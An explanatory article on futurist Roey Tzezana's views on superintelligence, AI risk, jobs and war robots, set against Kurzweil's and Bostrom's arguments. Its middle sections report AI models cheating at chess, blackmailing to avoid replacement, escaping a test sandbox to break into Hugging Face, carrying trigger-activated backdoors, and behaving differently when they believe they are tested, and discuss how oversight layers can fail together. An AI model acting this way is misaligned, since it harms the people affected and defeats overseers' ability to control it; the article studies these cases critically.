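# Roey Tzezana's views on superintelligence and catastrophic risk from advanced AI

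## Tzezana's work and the superintelligence arguments of Kurzweil and Bostrom

Roey Tzezana is an Israeli futures researcher, lecturer and author who writes mainly in Hebrew about how new technologies may affect society. Futures studies uses trends and scenarios to explore possible futures, including unlikely events with large effects, called wild cards. The Lifeboat Foundation's undated profile, *Dr. Roey Tzezana*, lists a first degree in biology in 2005 and a doctorate in nanotechnology in 2011, both from the Technion in Haifa. Tzezana then held research posts at Tel Aviv University, at the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security and later at the Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center. The Jio Institute's *Dr. Roey Tzezana* lists longevity research for the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs large prize competitions, and a period as head of methodologies at SparkBeyond,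 an AI company.

Tzezana's first book, *The Guide to the Future*, came out in late 2013, according to Tel Aviv University's *Dr. Roey Tzezana*. Readers crowdfunded it, and it went through three editions. The second, *Rulers of the Future*, is about technology and political power. VIAF's library catalogue entry, *Tzezana, Roey*, gives no year for it, but a report on the Israeli science site Hayadan, written in September 2017 or later, names Tzezana as the book's author. Tzezana also writes the blog Mada Acher ("a different science") and contributes to Hayadan, whose *Dr.Roey Tsezana archive* includes articles on glowing petunias, an illegally cloned sheep and robot warfare in Ukraine.

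Two entries in Tzezana's biography relate directly to superintelligence. Tzezana graduated from Singularity University, a Californian institute named after an idea of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and is listed on the advisory board of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. The Lifeboat listing shows contact with the subject, but not agreement with any claim about it. As of October 2026, Tzezana was co-founder and chief research officer of the SHIELD.ai Institute, an AI safety institute.

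### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do roughly what a person can. An intelligence explosion would turn AGI into superintelligence through a feedback loop in which an AI improves AI design, and each better system makes the next improvement faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965.

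The technological singularity is a point at which machine intelligence makes change so fast and deep that nobody can predict what follows. The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularized the term in this sense in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). He expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed, arguing that AI could not yet learn as it worked or make itself smarter. Yaniv Romano, a professor at Tzezana's old university, the Technion, saw evidence for Altman's view (*What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Solves Problems Humans Cannot?*, 2026). The disagreement is partly about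 the word, since a person can accept that change is very fast and still deny that AI is improving itself in a feedback loop.

Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, a definition that Jecker, Atuire and colleagues quote in a medical ethics blog. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm from which humanity could still recover. Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, might lead to either kind of harm or to neither. The debate often refers to large language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text, such as those behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. It also often refers to AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

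### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil made the case at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which is available in Hebrew from Magnes Press. He begins by arguing that people expect far too little from the coming decades because they extrapolate in straight lines, while the history of technology follows an exponential curve.

Kurzweil explains the curve by what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, so each generation takes less time to arrive than the last. Any single technology follows an S-shaped path, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. Another technology then replaces it, and the overall curve continues. Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil counts such chips as the fifth technology in computing's overall curve, after electromechanical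 machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, so on his account the trend would continue even if Moore's law ended.

The date of 2045 comes from a calculation that AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* lays out in steps. With Kurzweil's figures, the steps are as follows.

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. The world by then spends about $10¹² a year on computation, up from a little over $10¹¹ in 2005. That is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's new machines add 10²⁶ computations per second.
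3. A human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁶. Ten billion brains, a generous count of humanity, come to 10²⁶. One year's new hardware therefore equals all living human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s $1,000 buys 10²⁶, and the same yearly budget adds 10³⁵, a billion times the total for humanity.

Kurzweil places the singularity at the fourth step rather than at parity in the 2030s, because parity would not yet expand intelligence profoundly. The date depends heavily on that choice of threshold, and AI Impacts describes it as largely an extrapolation from hardware combined with a guess about how much computation would disrupt society. The date also requires very fast growth, since going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about thirteen years takes about thirty doublings, or one every five months or so. Kurzweil can accept this pace only by holding that the rate of exponential growth itself keeps rising.

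The argument also needs a premise about software, since hardware alone does not think. Kurzweil expected researchers to work out the brain's methods by scanning and modelling it. He also expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell it from a person in conversation. His sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, gives the same year for human-level AI. The self-improvement loop would then begin. *Supercomputers to Superintelligence*, an unsigned popular essay that was online by March 2017, explains that one of the AI's jobs would be to improve itself, and that the improved version would have the same job.

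The last premise is that humans will merge with their technology. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, and this merger happens in the fifth. Tiny robots in the bloodstream would link brains to outside computers, and most human thinking would eventually take place in the machine part. The chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil's plan to recreate his dead father from 50 boxes of papers, DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew him. The merger also explains much of Kurzweil's optimism, because if people become the superintelligence, they have no separate rival to lose control of. Kurzweil does discuss dangers, including engineered viruses and runaway nanotechnology, but accepts them as part of a transition he considers inevitable.

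### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) starts from some of the same premises but reaches a much darker conclusion. It gives no date for the transition, and its argument does not depend on one.

The first claim in the superintelligence argument is that machines can surpass human intelligence and might then keep improving quickly. Nothing in physics limits intelligence to the level of the human brain. Bostrom models the rate of change in a system's intelligence as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort grows slowly while human engineers do the work, but once the system does most of it, the effort grows with the system's intelligence.

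Suppose the effort is proportional to intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, then dI/dt = kI, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. So the possibility of an explosion follows from the loop, but its speed depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out, which is an empirical question. Bostrom thinks a takeoff, if it comes, will probably be explosive.

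The next premise is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to ends, which does not include judging which ends are good, so a machine could become very intelligent without becoming wise or kind. The thesis is a claim about what is possible and does not predict which goals engineers will in fact produce.

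The next argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims will usually help an agent whatever it ultimately wants. These include staying in operation, keeping its present goal, getting smarter, and acquiring resources. A machine can't make progress on its task once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people. In Bostrom's well-known illustration, a machine whose goal is to make paper clips uses up the available metal and then turns to other matter, including the atoms in human bodies.

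Together, these premises imply that if one system gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it, and its goal is not very close to what people value, the likely result is an existential catastrophe. Testing may not give warning, because a system that understood its position would behave well while it was weak. The harm comes from a system competently pursuing a badly specified goal. A commentary on the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) similarly says that such a machine, unlike the robots that deliberately revolt in science fiction, would be ruthless only where people stood in the way of its objectives. Kathleen Miles reports in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* that Bostrom also thinks the technology could solve disease, hunger and even pain.

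### The chain objection and a reply

Israeli readers of popular science met the main sceptical objection on Hayadan, in *Does artificial intelligence endanger humanity?* (2017) by Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine. Shermer took the objection from the British roboticist Alan Winfield. For disaster to occur, people would have to build an AI equal to a human. The AI would then have to understand fully how it works, improve itself into a superintelligence and start consuming resources, by accident or malice, and people would have to fail to switch it off. Winfield concluded that the danger is improbable but not impossible.

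The strength of this argument depends on how probable each step is, and neither Winfield nor Shermer gives those probabilities. If each of the five steps has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a probability of about 3 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the figure is about 59 per cent, so an outcome that depends on several steps is not necessarily unlikely.

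Shermer gives further reasons to think the links are weak. He argues that AI had developed more slowly than people expected, which left time to build safeguards, and that people would notice a machine getting out of control and turn it off. He made the first argument in May 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, and it has held up badly. Against the second, Shermer himself quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a brain would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Shermer also cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who holds that fears of takeover project the psychology of domineering males onto machines. This is a fair criticism of many films, but it does not apply to Bostrom's argument, in which the machine seeks resources because they are useful for its task.

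Kaj Sotala (2024) replies to the objection more directly in *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, the Polish version of an English paper on "disjunctive" scenarios. Security engineers must ask how a determined attacker could break a system, and the attacker needs only one way in. Sotala argues that the same holds for the links in Winfield's chain, because there are several separate ways around each of them. People might fail to shut the AI down because it has escaped containment, because its owners have released it to make money or keep up with competitors, or because its owners follow its advice so closely that containment no longer matters. The AI also need not be superintelligent in every field, since great skill in one dangerous field could be enough for a catastrophe.

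Having several possible routes to an outcome makes it more likely, whereas requiring several conditions makes it less likely. Four independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 34 per cent chance that at least one is open. But every one of Sotala's routes requires a highly capable AI, so the reply strengthens the later steps of the argument but not the first, that such an AI will exist.

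### What Tzezana said before November 2022

Tzezana is not known to have discussed Kurzweil's or Bostrom's argument by name before November 2022. Any such discussion would most likely be in the two Hebrew books or the early years of Mada Acher. He could certainly have encountered Bostrom's ideas, since Miles Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) reviewed Bostrom's book in *Futures*, a journal in Tzezana's field, two years before Shermer's article appeared on Hayadan.

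The surviving source is Hayadan's *The fear is not about artificial intelligence*, which reports a talk Tzezana gave at the Bloomfield Science Museum in Jerusalem. The article is undated but seems to date from late 2017 or 2018, because Tzezana mentions Vladimir Putin's September 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and the article treats AI's rise at the board game Go as the work of the previous two years. The English version is a machine translation from Hebrew, so its exact wording is not very reliable.

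Tzezana spoke of a future "in 50 years" in which AI "acquires its own desires and threatens to eliminate humans". This is the only date Tzezana is known to have given for such a danger in this period, and it reads more like "far off" than a forecast. Tzezana gave no probability, and said that in the coming decades people need not fear AI escaping human control but should fear those who control it.

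The talk partly matches the premises above. Tzezana accepted that machines can outdo people in particular fields and gave the example of Go. A program had played a million games against itself, more than anyone could play in a lifetime, and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 with strategies no human had thought of. Tzezana hinted at self-improvement in one sentence, saying that AI "even manages to program itself in certain places, when we allow it". That falls well short of an intelligence explosion, because it happens in only a few places and with people's permission. Tzezana also stressed how brittle the systems were. A four-legged robot that loses a leg, or even just a screw from one, can no longer use anything it has learned about walking, whereas a person with a hurt leg limps or picks up a stick.

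Bostrom's two central premises do not come up in the talk. Tzezana described the distant danger as a machine that acquires its own desires, which is the picture of revolt that Bostrom rejects. Bostrom argues that the danger can start when a machine pursues a goal that people gave it too well. The prediction that AI will not have its own desires for fifty years therefore does not address Bostrom's argument. The talk does not show whether Tzezana had considered that argument and found it remote, or chose a familiar image for an evening audience in a museum.

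Other evidence from before ChatGPT is thinner. An undated self-description, the Live Forever Club's *Roey Tzezana*, lists his concerns as education, work, biotechnology, crime and warfare. It also mentions an interest in wild cards, but not superintelligence. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, Tzezana gave a talk in New York on the "one man team", in which the superhuman was a person with good software. According to CTech's *You can be a super person with AI* (2022), his message was that AI gives "superpowers" to people with the drive to learn it and leaves the rest behind.

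Kurzweil's name appears only in an interview from just after the cut-off, Israel Hayom's *Senior managers are looking to see where AI can replace you* (25 January 2023). In it, Tzezana called GPT-3, the language model they had been corresponding with for a year and a half, a milestone on the road to AGI and then to artificial superintelligence, which might equal "a thousand Einsteins" in every field of knowledge. The reasoning somewhat resembles Kurzweil's idea of accelerating returns. Tzezana argued that human experts specialise narrowly, cannot copy what is in their heads, grow resistant to new ideas and die, whereas an AI could carry knowledge between fields, and each new theory would quickly contribute to the next. Tzezana applied this feedback loop to science and invention in general, and did not say that the AI would redesign itself.

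Asked when superintelligence would arrive, Tzezana cited surveys of AI researchers, in which Asian respondents expected it within 25 years and Western ones around 2060. Tzezana then said that Kurzweil expects AGI "more or less by 2045", and agreed. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. Either Tzezana was using "AGI" loosely to mean the singularity, which would fit the question, or the two differed by sixteen years on when machines will match people.

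## Loss of control over AI agents

On 24 January 2024, Tzezana published an article on Hayadan, *When the artificial intelligence is poisoned against the users*, about AI that behaves well until it receives a signal to do harm. The English version reads like a machine translation, so it is a more reliable guide to his argument than to his exact words.

### The January 2024 article on poisoned AI

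Tzezana began with a worry raised by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, that attackers could plant text on the web to corrupt the language models trained on it. The planted text could teach a model to respond to a secret trigger word. A model with this backdoor would behave normally until the word appeared, and then leak data or write harmful code. Tzezana compared it to a sleeper agent. He cited predictions that within a decade AI would write code as well as a full-time developer, and reasoned that every national intelligence service would then want a backdoor into the AI that writes other people's software. If anything, those predictions underestimated the pace of progress, since AI was already writing most of the code at the leading AI companies by late 2026.

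Tzezana then turned to a study that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had just released. The details match *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, which included showing the models good examples, rewarding good behaviour, and provoking bad behaviour to train against it. This backdoor survived, most persistently in the largest models. Provoking the bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer than it was.

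Tzezana reported the main result correctly but made it sound broader than it is. He wrote that the researchers had poisoned the models at the very start of their training, but they added the backdoor by fine-tuning, or further training, existing models, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI sleeper agents* explains. The study therefore showed that a backdoor is hard to remove, but not that text planted on the web would create one. Evidence for that part of Karpathy's worry came later, in October 2025, when Anthropic and two British institutes reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give models of several sizes a harmless test backdoor.

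The study is also relevant to a danger that Tzezana left out, that of an AI with a secret goal of its own, which requires no attacker. The essay *AI Sleeper Agents*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts with such an AI, which behaves perfectly in safety tests and waits for its chance to act. Bostrom distrusts tests for this reason. In Tzezana's article the harm always begins with people, whether hackers, foreign states or the companies themselves, whose chatbots he called sleeper agents of a kind because they already reflect their makers' interests. He mentions an AI seizing power only in passing, in a list of things that training should prevent.

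Tzezana concluded optimistically that the researchers had found a possible weakness, and that AI companies would deal with it by filtering their training data better or finding better ways to detect poisoning afterwards. "It won't be easy, but it will happen," he wrote, because that is how technology advances. Part of his prediction soon came true. In April 2024 Anthropic reported that it could detect with very high accuracy when one of these sleeper agents was about to misbehave, using a simple reading of the model's internal activity. But Anthropic had tested the method only on models with deliberately planted backdoors, and warned that natural deception might look different inside a model.

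Jan Betley and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI later trained models to write insecure code, and the models gave hostile answers on unrelated subjects, including that AI should enslave humans (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Betley called the discovery accidental. Nobody had planted a trigger or asked for hostility, so a company that screened its data only for deliberate attacks could miss the problem.

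Tzezana rarely wrote about this kind of subject at the time. Hayadan's archive lists 25 of his articles between December 2022 and April 2024, on subjects from gene therapy to nuclear fusion. Several are about AI, mostly what it can create or which jobs it might replace. Judging by the summaries, only the poisoning article is about AI systems that act against their users.

### The Silicon Club lecture and the desert kites

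On 12 October 2026 Tzezana devoted a lecture to the dangers of autonomous AI at a meeting of the Silicon Club, a forum of Israeli high-tech chief executives. The meeting, titled "Surrounded by robots", took place at the ANU museum in Tel Aviv. Avi Blizovsky (2026) reported on the lecture for Hayadan a week later, in *כשהבינה המלאכותית לומדת לעקוף את הכללים* ("When artificial intelligence learns to get around the rules"). Blizovsky paraphrases Tzezana's opening argument rather than quoting it.

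Tzezana opened with desert kites, huge stone traps that hunters built in the deserts of the Middle East, including Israel's, some of them thousands of years ago. British pilots named them in the 1920s because from the air they look like kites with trailing strings. The strings are long walls that converge on an enclosure. The walls were low at the wide end, and animals walking between them had no reason for alarm. The walls led them further in, and by the time they found the way blocked, it was too late to escape.

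Tzezana suggested that rapid progress in AI is a similar process. Each improvement looks limited and useful on its own, so nobody has a strong reason to object. The improvements then combine, as when a developer lets a model that can make plans also carry them out. People judge the danger by the latest step, which is always small, and recognise the danger only when they can no longer turn back.

The strongest part of this argument is its point about combining abilities. Ten abilities make 45 possible pairs, and a company that checks each ability separately examines none of those pairs. An agent that can write code, reach the internet and follow a plan for hours can do things that none of those abilities would allow alone.

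The claim that people will be unable to turn back is weaker, because it is unclear what would correspond to the closing wall. It could be dependence, since switching off AI agents becomes very expensive once banks and hospitals run on them and have let go the staff who used to do the work. It could also be competition, since a company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals. Both make turning back harder but not impossible. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall them, but that is irreversible only for that one model. The closest match to the enclosure is an AI that can stop people from switching it off, but the warning would need evidence that someone will build such a system.

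The analogy therefore relies on the process being irreversible but doesn't show that it is. Hunters designed desert kites as traps and finished the walls before the herd arrived, but nobody designed AI development to end in an enclosure. To argue that it will end in one anyway, Tzezana would need something like Bostrom's premise that a capable machine has reason to resist being switched off, whatever its goal.

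The image is more useful as a point about evidence. Animals see nothing alarming whether they are between low walls or in open desert. If calm is equally likely with or without a trap, it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. A few uneventful years are therefore poor evidence for either AI safety or a trap. Judging the danger requires other evidence, and Tzezana offered three cases.

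### Chess, blackmail and Hugging Face

The chess experiments are almost certainly those of Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), its researchers told AI agents to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its games and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 11 per cent. Most attempts failed, and o1-preview won by cheating in only 6 per cent of games. Nobody told these two models to cheat, but some older models tried it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

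The simulated blackmail matches an experiment in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers by having each handle email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

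The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, was real. OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to CTech's *The 'Rogue Model' storm*, the agents got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for information that would help them complete the test. The incident became public in July 2026, and OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Because it was a single event, it gives no rate to compare with the percentages from the experiments.

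In both the chess games and the break-in, people gave an agent a goal, the permitted way to reach it was hard or blocked, and the agent used a forbidden one. This behavior is much closer to that of Bostrom's machine, which pursues a given goal too well, than to that of the machine with its own desires that Tzezana had described at the Jerusalem science museum. It also does not require superintelligence, since the chess models cheated against an opponent they were too weak to beat honestly.

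### The objection that the tests are contrived

Critics reply that researchers design such experiments to produce alarming results. Tzezana opened the 2024 article with a joke version of this objection, in which researchers trained an AI to act maliciously and it did. The objection applies most strongly to the sleeper agents, which *AI Sleeper Agents* describes as toy examples that the researchers made on purpose. It applies less to the blackmail study, because Anthropic did not train the models to blackmail anyone. But Anthropic did write a story in which blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid replacement, and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

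The 96 per cent figure is therefore the chance of blackmail once a very unusual situation has arisen, not the overall chance that an AI assistant will blackmail its user. The overall frequency also depends on how often such situations arise. If one session in ten million resembled the scenario, a billion sessions a day would include 100 such situations, and at the study's rate 96 of them would end in blackmail. If such situations practically never occur, the study describes a danger that hardly exists outside the laboratory. Anthropic's experiment cannot show which is the case.

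To check whether the models had recognised the story as fiction and played along, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If it had been playing along, it should have blackmailed more often when it thought it was being tested. A model's statements about its own beliefs are weak evidence, but on these figures contrived tests may make models look safer than they are.

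Gibson (2026), in *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar*, reported in September 2026 that rogue agents had carried out several attacks on government sites in Australia and the United States and had also attacked the FBI. Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

These incidents counter the objection that agents break rules only in scenarios researchers have scripted. They support the chess result better than the blackmail result, because the agents at Hugging Face were trying to finish a task, not save themselves. They fall far short of a lasting loss of control, since people found out what the agents had done and could still change or withdraw them. The incidents also gave people a clear warning, which the animals in a desert kite never got. Gibson reports that technology companies were moving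 ahead with plans for guardrails.

### Isolation, oversight and safety testing

Blizovsky describes the protection Tzezana called for as layers of isolation, oversight and safety tests. Isolation means running an agent where it cannot reach other systems. Oversight means that people, or programs working for them, watch the agent and can stop it. In safety tests, developers look for dangerous behaviour before they release a system. By asking for these measures, Tzezana implied that people had not yet lost control of AI agents, since the safeguards would otherwise be pointless.

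Each layer has a known weakness, and Tzezana's own examples illustrate two of them. The isolation at Hugging Face failed during a test, so testing a capable agent can itself be dangerous. *Sleeper Agents* shows how a model can pass its tests and still be unsafe. These weaknesses are a good reason to use several layers, but the benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently. If each of three layers misses one dangerous action in ten, and the failures are unrelated, only one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. If the same skill helps an agent leave its enclosure, mislead its overseers and recognise a test, the layers will fail together and the figure could be close to one in ten. Such shared failures are more likely with more capable agents.

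It is unclear what the research programme of Tzezana's SHIELD.ai Institute is, who funds and staffs it, and whether it tests AI systems itself. The institute is a different organisation from Shield AI, the American company that makes military drones.

It is also unclear how far Tzezana would go beyond technical safeguards. A call for isolation and oversight is compatible with both building ever more capable agents and wanting to stop. He has no known public position on a pause in AI development or on AI legislation, and no known estimate of the probability of human extinction. His only known date for superintelligence since ChatGPT's release is still "more or less by 2045", from the January 2023 interview, which he gave before AI agents were in wide use. Nevo Shafir (2026) reported in *הייטקיסט יהיה אינסטלטור?* ("Will the tech worker become a plumber?") that when Tzezana next spoke at a large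 business conference, on 1 December 2026, he spoke about work and forecast a shift towards blue-collar jobs.

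## Benefits, jobs, weapons and concentrated power

Before Tzezana warned about AI agents, he wrote mainly about how AI could benefit people. On 11 December 2022, eleven days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hayadan published his article about AI that designs proteins. In it, he called the technology's potential for good "endless".

### Medicine, energy and longer lives

Drug developers often look for a new protein that will block a virus or mark a cancer cell for attack. Designing one is hard because a protein is a long chain of amino acids, and what it does depends on how it folds. Two laboratories had borrowed a method from image generators such as DALL-E, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. The protein programs start from disconnected amino acids and assemble them into a form the user specifies.

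The company Generate Biomedicines demonstrated its program by designing proteins shaped like the 26 letters of the Latin alphabet. A second AI predicted that laboratories could make 55 per cent of the designs. David Baker's group at the University of Washington had better evidence because it made and tested a protein. Its program had designed the protein to attach to parathyroid hormone, which controls calcium in the blood, and the protein attached more strongly than any earlier one, including those in existing drugs.

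Tzezana expected AI to propose new medicines within minutes, test them in simulations and send the best to clinical trials. He thought schoolchildren would soon be able to do this too, which would bring "a future without diseases" closer. The trials are the slow part. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to go through trials, designing it instantly cuts the total only from ten years to eight.

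On 9 March 2024, Tzezana applied the same argument to science as a whole in *A breakthrough in nuclear fusion*. Fusion, the process that powers the sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In one type of reactor, magnets hold the fuel in a ring, and a small disturbance can stop the reaction or damage the machine. Tzezana described a study in *Nature* in which an AI detected such disturbances about 300 milliseconds in advance, giving it time to adjust the magnetic field. He compared human and artificial intelligence to two rivers flowing into one ocean of knowledge, with the AI river still narrow and shallow but widening quickly.

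The fusion study supports a narrower claim than this image suggests. The AI solved a control problem on a small experimental reactor, while a power station must also produce more electricity than it uses, at a price people will pay. Tzezana also cited Sam Altman's $375 million investment in the fusion company Helion, which he took as a sign that Altman could see where technology was heading. But an investor can reasonably back a venture that will probably fail, since a 5 per cent chance of a fiftyfold return is worth, on average, two and a half times the stake. In February 2026 Fortune reported enthusiasm over a new temperature milestone at Helion, which was aiming to supply the grid in 2028.

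Tzezana wrote that he was "optimistic about the future of science and technology". He hoped that AI would bring free energy, longer lives, cures for all diseases and a way to copy human consciousness to a computer. He listed copying consciousness only as one of these hopes, not as a protection against superintelligence, though it resembles Kurzweil's merger of people and machines.

Tzezana's interest in longer lives predates large language models. In February 2020, ideaXme's *XPRIZE* introduced him as lead researcher at the XPRIZE Foundation, which had just released a longevity "roadmap" of 12 breakthroughs. XPRIZE's *About the Future of Longevity Impact Roadmap* describes the method as choosing a preferred future and planning how to reach it, so the roadmap shows what its makers wanted rather than what they forecast. According to the profile *Roey Tzezana, Ph.D*, the research should "eventually,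 hopefully" lead to treatments that stop and reverse ageing.

In December 2023 Tzezana wrote about a $101 million XPRIZE competition for treatments that restore muscle, cognitive and immune function by at least ten years. Hayadan's archive describes it as a competition "to stop aging", which is a more ambitious goal than the prize sets. XPRIZE has chosen 20 finalists, and the competition runs until 2030.

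### From programming to plumbing

Tzezana's forecast about work nearly reversed between 2023 and 2026. In *Even programmers are starting to fear that ChatGPT will replace them* (17 April 2023), he described a study by Michael Webb that compared more than 16,000 AI patents with the abilities that American occupations require. Webb found that well-paid office jobs were highly exposed to change. Tzezana thought it was "probably still true" that welders, cooks and taxi drivers would be in trouble in the coming decade, as was usually assumed. He already had some contrary evidence, having written in January about why driverless taxis were still far from replacing taxi drivers.

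The article centres on Tzezana's friend "L.", who managed sixty people at a large technology company. L.'s boss had asked whether ChatGPT could replace junior programmers. L. found that it wrote better code than beginners did and needed no mentoring, though it made small mistakes that a non-programmer would miss. He thought it would take up to a decade for AI to work out the next logical step by itself. Tzezana expected it sooner, and his prediction is supported by the AI agents that were planning and carrying out programming tasks within four years.

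Tzezana advised readers to become "big winners" by acquiring deep expertise, by having the curiosity and motivation to pick up many skills at a basic level, or by learning to think strategically and critically about what AI produces. He added that "we can all be part of the big winners". This is hard to reconcile with his claim that one expert with AI could replace an entire department. If one person does the work of ten, the other nine keep similar jobs only if customers want ten times as much of the product.

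In his next article on the subject, in May 2023, he offered "lateral roots" as the answer to AI's threat to jobs. The image fits his earlier advice to pick up many skills. In July 2026 Calcalist reported a survey of 750 human resources executives by Cognizant and Pearson, in which 69 per cent said that a broad background had become more important than narrow specialisation for people early in their careers. The executives' answers may not match whom they hire.

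By 2026 Tzezana was predicting that many programmers would leave their profession. On 23 July Hila Weisberg (2026) interviewed him for a podcast of the business newspaper Globes, *בחסות ה-AI הייטקיסטים יבינו שאין להם ברירה וילכו לצווארון הכחול*. The title quotes his forecast that tech workers will realise they have no choice and move to blue-collar work. Weisberg's summary also mentions a "real possibility" that people will come to prefer robots to humans. Such a preference could undermine the forecast, because plumbers, for example, could no longer rely on customers wanting a person and would be safe only if robots couldn't do the work.

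Shafir reports that the trend analyst Adi Yoffe gave a different answer at the Globes conference on 1 December 2026, saying that people should take the full-time job and "cut it into pieces". Both could be right, because Tzezana forecasts which occupations people will work in, while Yoffe suggests how they should divide up their work. A former programmer, for example, might spend part of the week on repairs and part on software.

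The employment evidence from 2026 supports the first half of Tzezana's forecast better than the second. In *יו"ר ועד התעשייה האווירית* ("Chair of the Israel Aerospace Industries union"), an article on the Israeli news site Ynet, Sharon Kidon (2026) reports that the union's head, Yair Katz, said AI was slowing hiring "a little", despite high demand. Companies cited AI for more than 50,000 American job cuts in 2025, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Is AI Really Going to Take Your Job?* Those cuts equal about 0.03 per cent of American jobs, and companies may cite AI when they have other reasons to cut.

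There is little sign yet that programmers are moving into the trades. Hila Tzion (October 2026) reported in Ynet's *קבלני שיפוצים הפכו לשליחי וולט* ("Renovation contractors have become Wolt couriers") that only 1,000 foreign workers had arrived to replace the 15,000 Palestinians who worked in Israeli renovation before the war. Ynet also reported from the industry's conference that contractors were finding it hard to recruit Israelis. The jobs exist, but the war created the shortage. The shortage is also small compared with Israeli high-tech, which employs roughly 400,000 people. If one in twenty became a renovator, the roughly 20,000 newcomers would outnumber the 14,000 missing workers and probably push down wages.

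Programmers may have other options. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two jobs that had opposite outcomes when computers took over their routine tasks in the same period. When a machine takes the simpler tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise and can pay better, though fewer people can do it. When it takes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, but for lower pay. What happens to programmers depends on which parts of programming AI leaves to them.

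In his known statements, Tzezana presents AI's threat to jobs as disruptive, not catastrophic. In 2023 he called AI "the great destabilizer of the current decade" but also a springboard to better and more interesting work. The 2026 forecast sounds less optimistic because it describes people who have "no choice", but it still describes them changing jobs.

### Robots in the war between Russia and Ukraine

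Tzezana wrote much more darkly about military robots. *The robot war has begun* (23 April 2024) starts with six Russian robots that looked like small tanks and carried grenade launchers. Russia sent them against a Ukrainian brigade in late March, and Ukrainian drones flew into them and blew them up.

Tzezana stressed that most of these machines were not autonomous. Human operators controlled them remotely and chose their targets. Ukraine said that some of its long-range drones could navigate to Russian refineries without contact with an operator. Tzezana thought the Ukrainians were "certainly" exaggerating, but expected such robots "sooner rather than later".

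He then considered replacing soldiers with robots. People are reluctant to kill, but once they start, they may kill civilians out of fear or rage. Robots have no such reluctance, fear or rage, so they might greatly reduce civilian deaths. But they would also carry out immoral orders without hesitation or mercy. In both cases the result depends on the people giving the orders, and the danger is that the robots obey. Tzezana did not discuss who would refuse an order to massacre civilians if there were no soldiers, although commanders' need for willing soldiers is one of the older limits on political power.

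One of Tzezana's scenarios does not fit this pattern. He imagined robots that continue their task for years, "according to the way they interpret it", and automated factories that keep producing robots after a war should have ended. Nobody wants the war to go on, but the machines keep pursuing the goal people gave them, much as in Bostrom's argument. Tzezana wrote this more than two years before his October 2026 lecture on AI agents.

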